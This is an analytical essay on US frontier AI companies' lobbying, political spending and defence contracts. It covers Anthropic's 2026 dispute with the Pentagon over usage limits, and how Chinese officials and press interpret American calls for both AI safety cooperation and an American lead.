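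Industry-funded campaigns have also argued that state AI regulation would help China. In 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China and the need to protect America's competitive edge. The project's chief executive has said that a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead".

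These advertisements had some basis in fact. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. She contrasts that record with what leading Chinese companies have done since. Tencent published an 81-page system card with independent tests, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control. Chinese officials have also announced plans for a broad AI law. The claim that American rules would burden only Americans was therefore more plausible in 2024 than it is now.

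### Political committees

The largest sums go into elections. A *super PAC* is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts to influence elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched one called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. Its aims, as quoted by Transformer, include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere who share its views.

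Brockman's contribution resembles an executive's signature on a public statement. The money came from him rather than OpenAI, but he is senior enough that a legislator could reasonably wonder whether he was speaking for himself or for the company.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said the group wanted transparency from developers and export controls on chips to keep America ahead of authoritarian rivals, and that it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something stronger.

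Both camps use the leadership message but draw opposite conclusions from it. Leading the Future argues that regulation would hand China the lead, while the group that Anthropic funds argues that chip sales would. Nvidia has a third version, calling export controls "misguided" and arguing that America wins by selling its technology to the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. Voters may see little of this debate. Leading the Future's best-known campaign was against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, but its advertisements attacked him over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration authorities.

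### Where lobbying contradicts the statement

To control the pace of AI development, the US government would have to know what companies are training, have the legal power to enforce a limit, and reach some arrangement with China. Different kinds of lobbying affect these requirements differently.

Chip controls don't prevent the government from inspecting or limiting American companies. They may also help with pacing abroad, since there would be fewer large data centres to watch. They make an arrangement with China harder to reach, for the reasons that apply to Amodei's essays, but a person can consistently want both the controls and an arrangement. Buchanan apparently wants both. He worked on AI policy in the White House that introduced the controls, and he later signed the statement.

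Anyone who asks for a tool to pace AI development but pays to defeat every binding safety rule that might provide it is contradicting themselves. The signatories argue that competition prevents companies from slowing down alone, so the tool must be able to bind a company that would rather not slow down.

A company's opposition to state AI laws can be hard to interpret. The company may want a single national law instead, as Leading the Future's backers say they do. There is a respectable argument for this, since California cannot negotiate with China. But while Congress passes nothing, the argument can also help companies avoid regulation. A good test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports a specific federal bill that includes penalties.

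| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Company's response | Lobbying | Compared with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533, including its chief executive | Endorsed it | Wants binding safety rules and strict chip controls | Supports it on rules; chip controls are compatible but make a deal with China harder |
| OpenAI | 330, including its chief scientist | Endorsed it | Asked in 2025 to override state laws; asked in September 2026 for mandatory federal rules | Contradicted it in 2025, supports it since; Brockman's super PAC pulls the other way |
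| Google | 191, including DeepMind's chief strategy officer | None by the next day | Complained in 2025 that policymakers dwelt too much on risk; wanted lighter chip controls | Silent on pacing, in tension on rules |
| Meta | 62, including its chief scientist | Declined to comment | Funds advertisements and super PACs against state rules | Contradicts it, unless Meta backs a binding federal law |

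"Contradicted" is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its 2025 position came before its 2026 endorsement, which makes the difference a change of mind. Since Lehane's September appeal to Congress, OpenAI's official lobbying has largely matched its endorsement. Brockman could remove much of the remaining doubt by getting his super PAC to support the rules Lehane requested.

Meta's position is the clearest. In a Wall Street Journal article published on the day of the statement, Zuckerberg called it dangerous to believe that AI is safe only if a few people control it. Meta's spending is consistent with his view, and Zhao's signature is not enough to show that the company holds a different one.

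A few days before the July statement, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in signing a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supporting open weights is compatible with pacing, since a government could limit how fast companies train new models and still let them publish old ones. But nobody can recall a published model, so the more capable the published models are, the less a slowdown at the leading companies would achieve. OpenAI's endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges this problem by mentioning work with "the open-source community", but does not solve it.

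Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Willison notes that in the company's response three days later, Amodei again warned that authoritarian states might build stronger models than America's. Amodei signed the call for an international effort in the same week. He has often taken both positions, but seldom so close together.

OpenAI's endorsement also changed the request slightly. The employees had asked the US government to *support* an international effort, while OpenAI hoped to contribute to work *led* by the US government. The emphasis on US leadership matches most of OpenAI's 2026 proposals, and a Chinese diplomat would notice the change.

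### Did the employees change company policy?

On 12 September, 46 days after the statement, Amodei published his essay and the other chief executives responded. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Pressure from employees may have led to these endorsements, but the timing alone does not establish that.

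The statement doesn't look much like a revolt by employees against their employers. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI nearly eight weeks earlier, on 4 June, and Hassabis had proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown two weeks before the statement. Amodei signed it himself, so it can hardly have put pressure on him. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise it, but according to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

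The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, better explains much of what followed. It alarmed both employees and executives, and it would probably have moved Altman towards pacing even if none of his staff had signed anything.

The companies with the most signatories were not consistently the ones that moved, which suggests that staff pressure was not the main cause. Musk endorsed pacing in September, although Mowshowitz had found Musk's company conspicuously missing from the list of signatories. Meta had dozens of signatories, including its chief scientist, but Zuckerberg did not join the other chief executives. In those two cases, the leader's view predicted the company's position much better than the number of employees who signed. Anthropic had the most signatories and the strongest policy, but the policy came first and may well have made signing easier.

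The statement could still have helped indirectly. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it to help establish *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Before July, an executive who favoured slowing down might have suspected that his competitors agreed, but he could not be sure they would say so in public. Afterwards he knew that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic had all accepted that the industry might need to slow down.

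That fits the speed of the September endorsements, since people who have been waiting for one another tend to act at about the same time. The speed doesn't prove it, because the chief executives might have responded just as quickly to Amodei's essay alone. But this is a more plausible role for the statement than compelling anyone to act.

Pachocki probably had more influence than the typical signatory. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI about how far and how fast to go. As chief scientist, he takes part in that debate whether or not he signs anything. His essay of 6 September warned about scaling at full speed, and Altman's endorsement came six days later. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap, three days before the essay.

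Some critics offer a commercial explanation for the companies' enthusiasm. After Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, topped a ranking, a Hacker News commenter quoted by Huxiu asked whether the Americans wanted to change the rules because they were losing. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press in late September that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Commercial interest could explain why a company would endorse the statement, but it is a less convincing explanation for the hundreds of engineers who did, some of whom criticised their employers. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

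The employees asked the US government for help and have so far received little. The incident channel with Beijing might eventually become part of a system for pacing, but it gives nobody a way to slow AI development. Amodei has since gone beyond the employees' general request and proposed principles for legislation that Congress could vote on. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing itself. Legislators will be able to check whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for all five.

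Unlike the Google petitions against military work, the July statement did not ask employers to give up anything. Thorbecke wrote on 1 December that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, which may lead to a harder test of employees' influence. If either company held back a finished model because its staff objected, it would lose sales that competitors could pick up, and outsiders would have much better evidence that employees can change what a frontier developer does.

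## Military and intelligence contracts as evidence of a company's position

The Google employees who petitioned against military work thought that a defence contract commits a company to a side. Someone who doubts the cooperation message can turn that thought into an argument:

1. What a company does reveals more about its position than what it says.
2. Working for the military or the intelligence agencies is something it does.
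3. That work puts the company on the American side against China.
4. The work therefore outweighs any call for cooperation with China.

Defence work can mean anything from summarising procurement rules to choosing targets, so how much it reveals about a company's position depends on what the company agreed to do.

### Defence work since 2024

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons. Within a year Meta and Anthropic had also made defence arrangements, and by the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements with four frontier developers.

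| Date | Company | Arrangement | Value | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors | Free | Logistics, planning, cyber defence |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Claude through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud | Undisclosed | Analysing secret intelligence and defence data |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker | Undisclosed | Defence against drones |
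| June 2025 | OpenAI | Pentagon prototype award | Up to $200 million | Warfighting and administration |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Pentagon prototype awards | Up to $200 million each | Warfighting, intelligence and administration |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Agreement for classified networks | Undisclosed | Military use, with OpenAI's own safety layers |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX, Reflection | Agreements for classified networks | Undisclosed | "Lawful operational use" |

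Meta's case suggests that defence work does not necessarily put a company on one side, because anyone can download its Llama models. Meta's terms had prohibited military use, but it made an exception for the United States a few days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older version of Llama. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it could not take the model back from anyone who had already downloaded it.

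The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the 2025 awards. In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) wrote that it wanted the companies to develop AI agents for "a variety of mission areas". Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon and to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The AI Now Institute reproduces passages in which the companies agree to forecast the risks of future models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise".

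The information clauses may matter more for cooperation with China than the word "warfighting" does. If an American developer and a Chinese one exchanged detailed safety test results, the Chinese developer would want to know whether the Pentagon would see them. The published passages don't require the American developer to share such results with the Pentagon, but the government blacked out much of the paperwork.

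### How much the money matters

Anthropic's award is worth up to $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter if spread evenly. In the third quarter of 2025, when the award was new, that was 1.8% of the company's $1.4 billion revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue had grown to $17 billion, and the same amount was 0.15% of it.

Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon didn't have to spend the full amount. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 when it signed OpenAI's award, according to the official notice on HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts. OpenAI was then earning at a rate of about $10 billion a year.

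The contracts are therefore weak evidence that any of these companies depends on the Pentagon financially. But a company that signs a contract too small to matter to its finances presumably has another reason to want the work. It may want influence or future sales to other agencies, or it may believe in the cause. Amodei says he does. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, opens with the importance of using AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries".

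Amodei also wrote there that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, it sacrificed more to keep Claude away from those firms than the Pentagon had offered to pay it at most. Anyone who thinks that deeds count for more than words should give this one more weight than the contract, and it supports the leadership message. (The figure is Anthropic's own, and the cut-off also helps protect Claude from imitators.)

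### Access to classified systems

Access to classified systems is better evidence of a company's sympathies than contract money, because it takes longer to get and demands more of the company. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company also built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

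Axios reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), two unnamed people told The New York Times in March that the military was using Anthropic's technology in the war against Iran.

A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this evidence that Anthropic wanted to help the United States fight and spy more effectively. The official would have less reason to conclude that Anthropic would do whatever Washington told it, since Anthropic, which had the deepest access of these companies, was the one that refused the Pentagon's terms.

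A company can also have its model on classified networks while having little access to them itself. Claude was on such networks, but the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it.

### What Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human involved.

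Pentagon officials objected to Anthropic's limits, telling Axios that arguing with a supplier over individual uses before or after an operation was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Thayer (2026) defends the government's position more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military relies on. But Anthropic had kept both limits in place since the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the military's adoption of it.

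Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to drop the limits on Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei noted that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential. He publicly refused the demand on the 26th.

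The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

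Officials did not always act as if they feared the company. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract wording, "I think we are very close here". In April the White House discussed Mythos with Amodei, and according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described government lawyers defending the label in May while the administration was working out how to adopt the model.

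### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers then contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that if the full ban stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. Anthropic was therefore more dependent on the government than the size of the award suggested, because the government could reduce its revenue far more by scaring off other customers than by cancelling its own contracts.

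Anthropic seems to have escaped most of that damage. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March, and the company's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times the figure a year earlier. But it lost the classified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's estimate that about 90% had already moved to other suppliers by 10 September.

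Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had applied the label under two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The judge wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties for a company's opinions.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk label that the Pentagon had placed on Anthropic under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label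 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

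The two courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing, which bears on whether a company's actions reveal more than its words. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term it considered essential. The California court found that the private negotiations stayed respectful for months and that the threats began only once the dispute became public. If the California court is right, Amodei's public statements put billions of dollars at risk, which makes them some of the best evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to lose.

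### How the other companies responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had told employees that afternoon that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered system of protections. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, but Biddle (2026) found in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

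On 1 May, seven companies signed agreements to put their AI on classified networks, and DW noted that Anthropic was not among them. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. Michael, who was not a neutral source, said in September that military users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

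Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees in their personal capacities. Much of the industry evidently thought a company should be free to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic's competitors still accepted them.

### What the refusal shows about China

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it will risk heavy losses to keep some limits on military use. Its leaders may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out such contradictory threats, and refusing helped the company recruit engineers. But it kept refusing after he carried out one of the threats, when a company that only wanted good publicity would have had strong reason to settle.

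The surveillance limit, however, protects Americans. Amodei's statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The usage policy that Anthropic applied to the Pentagon allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Under that policy, the Pentagon could use Claude to sift intercepted Chinese messages or to help break into a Chinese network.

The limit on autonomous weapons would protect Chinese soldiers as much as anyone else, but perhaps only temporarily. Amodei's main objection was that today's models are too unreliable. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable. He also wanted proper oversight of such weapons, so better reliability alone would not resolve his objection. Still, he was asking the Pentagon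 to wait, and he did not propose that the United States and China both give up these weapons.

The refusal is therefore almost no evidence of whether Anthropic would accept joint limits with China or treat it as a partner in dealing with the dangers of AI. It does give Chinese officials more reason to think that Anthropic believes in those dangers. Amodei was willing to lose military business partly because he thinks that AI models fail in ways their makers can't yet prevent, and he gives much the same reason for wanting to slow AI development.

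He also has more reason to think that Anthropic is not simply an arm of the American state, though this may not comfort him much. About six months after the dispute began, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models, so one company's refusal made little difference to what American forces could do.

### Arming and negotiating at the same time

A company's defence work would outweigh its call for cooperation only if companies that sincerely want cooperation were much less likely than others to do such work. That seems doubtful, since nearly every leading American developer does it, and Anthropic would like to resume it. In the earlier example, an official gives a company a 30% chance of being willing to accept binding limits. If 90% of willing companies and 95% of unwilling ones would accept a Pentagon contract (both figures are invented), learning that the company has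 one should lower his estimate only to about 29%. A frontier developer's refusal of all military work for fear of an arms race with China would be much stronger evidence, but none of the leading American developers has done this.

States have often built weapons and negotiated limits on them at the same time. In December 1979, NATO decided both to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first missiles arrived. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The deployment interrupted the talks, but it was not proof that the offer to negotiate was false.

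The comparison with NATO only partly helps the AI companies, because their military and intelligence contracts are compatible with support for arms control but aren't evidence of it. NATO had told the Soviet Union which missiles were open to negotiation, but no frontier developer has said what defence work it would give up if China accepted limits, and a company couldn't make that decision alone.

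Some military and intelligence contracts could support international cooperation. The American company Lockheed built Polaris nuclear missiles for submarines, and it also worked on the Corona satellites, which photographed Soviet missile sites. The United States later used similar satellites to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the SALT agreements. An AI company that helped American intelligence agencies detect large training runs in other countries would also be doing defence work, and an agreement with China to pace AI development would probably depend on such work.

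## How the Chinese government reads American AI companies

Chinese officials may know all about Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, its call for a slowdown and its support for chip controls, and still disagree about what the company wants. They could interpret a company that calls for both safety cooperation and an American lead in AI in at least four ways, and each would lead to a different response.

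| Reading | What Chinese officials would believe | How they would probably respond |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership is real | The company wants America to win, and its talk of cooperation is empty | Attack the chip controls and ignore the safety proposals |
| Disguise | The cooperation message is itself a way of holding China back | Attack the safety proposals too, whoever makes them |
| Separation | The company has two distinct messages, and each deserves its own answer | Reject the call for an American lead and take up the safety concern |
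| Washington only | What companies say hardly matters | Name no company, blame the US government and keep to the diplomatic timetable |

The leadership and disguise readings are easy to confuse because both involve distrust, but they would lead officials to respond differently if a company asked for shared limits and dropped its support for chip controls. Officials who had thought its cooperation message was empty would take more interest in it, while those who had thought it was a trap would still refuse.

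In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei both called for international safety cooperation and urged the United States to win the AI race. Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars all responded within a week, so the essay is a good test of how China reads that combination.

### Two answers from the foreign ministry

On 14 September, a Reuters reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about the weekend's calls for a slowdown. The reporter named Amodei, Altman and Musk, and mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance and serve no one's interest (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). He did not name any of the three men or say whether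 slowing down was a good idea.

A foreign ministry spokesman speaks for the government, so this was the most authoritative public reply to the essay. It was also vague about which fear Guo meant. He was dismissing the argument for a slowdown if he meant fear of AI, but objecting only to the leadership message if he meant fear of China. The wording in Xinhua's Chinese-language report is ambiguous too. Guo criticises people who spread "various threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事), and the headline calls these "AI threat narratives", which could mean stories about dangerous AI or about dangerous Chinese AI.

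The next day, Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its use to make biological weapons. Guo's answer, printed in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), was much milder. He had "noted recent remarks by some in the U.S. AI industry", and said that China took AI's risks seriously and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI getting out of control. He pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reported that he also said no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing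 AI.

The second answer makes it more likely that Guo had been objecting to fear of China. The two answers fit the separation reading fairly well, since he rebuked the talk of a Chinese threat and accepted that AI is dangerous. But the journalists had partly separated the two subjects for him, because Reuters asked about the passage on China and Bloomberg asked about risk. Still, the ministry could have ignored Bloomberg's question, or dismissed the risks as American marketing, as some people quoted in Chinese newspapers were doing that week.

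Guo did not respond to Amodei's proposals, including embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. He preferred to work through the UN, a polite alternative to a plan in which democracies agree on standards among themselves and then try to bring in China.

### Whom the commerce ministry was answering

China's commerce ministry used the harshest official language of that fortnight when its spokesperson accused the United States on 9 September of pursuing "technological hegemony". Amodei published his essay three days later, so the accusation was not one of the replies to it.

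The ministry's "hegemony" remark was about an advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had just issued, as Chen and Li (2026) confirm in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The advisory accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, including Claude and GPT, ABC News reported. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms for it. The spokesperson also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States about AI.

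The ministry's statement is close to what the Washington-only reading predicts. Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese developers of distillation in February, so the ministry had an obvious company to blame. Instead, it blamed the American government and offered talks with that government in the same statement. A more ordinary explanation is that only a government can impose sanctions, so a commerce ministry trying to prevent them would address the government whatever it thought of Anthropic.

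### The "Cold War playbook"

The *Global Times* is a tabloid that belongs to the same group as *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It is usually blunter and more nationalistic than the foreign ministry. Its editorial of 13 September called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The editors wrote that the essay's true purpose was to curb China's development, uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance, according to the English version quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

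The Chinese text, which Beijing Daily, the city's party newspaper, reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), shows that the editors had noticed the cooperation message. They attribute a two-step plan to Amodei. The United States would first widen its lead by cutting off technology that China needs, which they describe with the common expression 卡脖子, literally "to grip by the neck". It would then seek to negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions. Pursuing the two goals in sequence is one way the two messages can be consistent. Amodei had written that his steps need not come strictly in order, but the summary is otherwise fairly accurate.

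The editors also agreed that AI could escape human control and that this was a problem for all of humanity. But they rejected the idea of discussing the problem while containing China, which they called a delusion. The charge that Amodei wants to shut China out of global governance is less fair, since his plan eventually includes China.

The writers seem to have fitted Anthropic's chief executive into a story they already had. They linked his essay to Pax Silica, Washington's project to build AI supply chains with friendly countries. The headline on the reposted version calls the people behind the plan America's "tech right" (科技右翼), an odd label for him because Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in February.

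Global Times returned to the subject on 18 September with a longer article, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Its reporters reasoned that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief, and listed Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale, and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. They also noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month. Such purchases are better evidence of a company's intentions than speeches, but they don't show that Amodei was insincere, because he had never said that Anthropic would slow down alone.

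The article makes two accusations. The first is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI are using safety to protect their market position. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the reporters that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers for everyone else. The second accusation concerns confrontation with China, and here the only executive the article quotes is Amodei. If the reporters had thought that any American call for a slowdown was containment, they could have made the same charge against Altman and Musk. They made it against Amodei, who had asked for chip controls, and that fits the leadership reading better than the disguise reading.

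### The scholars' commercial explanation

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carried the first detailed responses from Chinese scholars and analysts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, called Amodei's essay contradictory because it asked for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. His description was accurate, since Amodei had written that his measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

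Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, put more weight on business. She said that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his own company, because Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, had made a similar argument in June about Anthropic's paper *2028*. Its article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) said that *2028* was meant to make Anthropic look superior, weaken its competitors and win government help with sales abroad. The newspaper's reporters had found Anthropic advertising for "geopolitical analysts" on salaries of up to $295,000. They also noted that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's, and suggested that it cut its prices.

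None of the four readings quite covers the commercial explanation, which holds that neither message is the company's real position because both are ways of making money. On this view, the company uses the leadership message to keep out Chinese competitors and the safety message to keep out small ones.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) helps explain why this view is so common. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American executives do. They follow the same posts and papers as their American counterparts, but they expect a coordinated plot against China and tend to miss sincere conviction and disagreements among Americans. At a conference in Seoul that summer, she explained Amodei's case for democracies leading in AI to a Chinese man with a long career around AI, who was baffled by its simplicity and asked, "It's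 this straightforward?"

The commercial explanation has some basis, since Anthropic told investors that it could lose business to copying by Chinese companies. But it doesn't explain well why Anthropic would risk billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms. It is also very hard to dispute, because someone who already believes it will see every further warning from Amodei as more advertising.

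Much of the evidence the Chinese press gave for this view came from Americans. The *Global Times* quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, and the former White House official David Sacks, who called the proposal "regulatory capture". Readers may therefore learn more from an article like this about which American critics its reporters found useful than about a distinctively Chinese assessment.

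Other scholars hardly discussed the companies. Xin Qiang, an expert on American politics at Fudan University, told Chen (2026) that Washington's fear of being overtaken was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Chen's article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, discusses Trump and the Speaker of the House before Amodei, and the experts she interviewed aimed most of their criticism at the US government.

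### Why a company may look like part of the state

Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics and AI research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said in the first *Global Times* report that once people believe AI will decide national security and even the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology company. Liu was explaining how such talk raises a company's influence and valuation, but it has another consequence that he did not discuss. If a company tells Washington that its models will decide the contest between the two countries, an official in Beijing has good reason to believe it and to treat the company as he would treat an American shipyard or missile factory.

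During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, several Chinese commentators surveyed in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* argued that when companies invoke national security to show their importance, they strengthen the government's claim to control what they make. Amodei had once compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, so on this view he could hardly be surprised when the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of such powerful technology. American officials warn that Chinese law can compel Chinese companies to help the state. The commentators asked how far anyone should trust American AI if the US government could likewise compel access to it.

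But the dispute also showed Chinese writers that the company and the government wanted different things. The state-affiliated outlet The Paper presented it mainly as a conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. TMTPost, a business and technology site, wrote that a hidden power struggle had become an open confrontation. It expected the government to win and said idealists like Anthropic were destined to end up "under the wheels of power".

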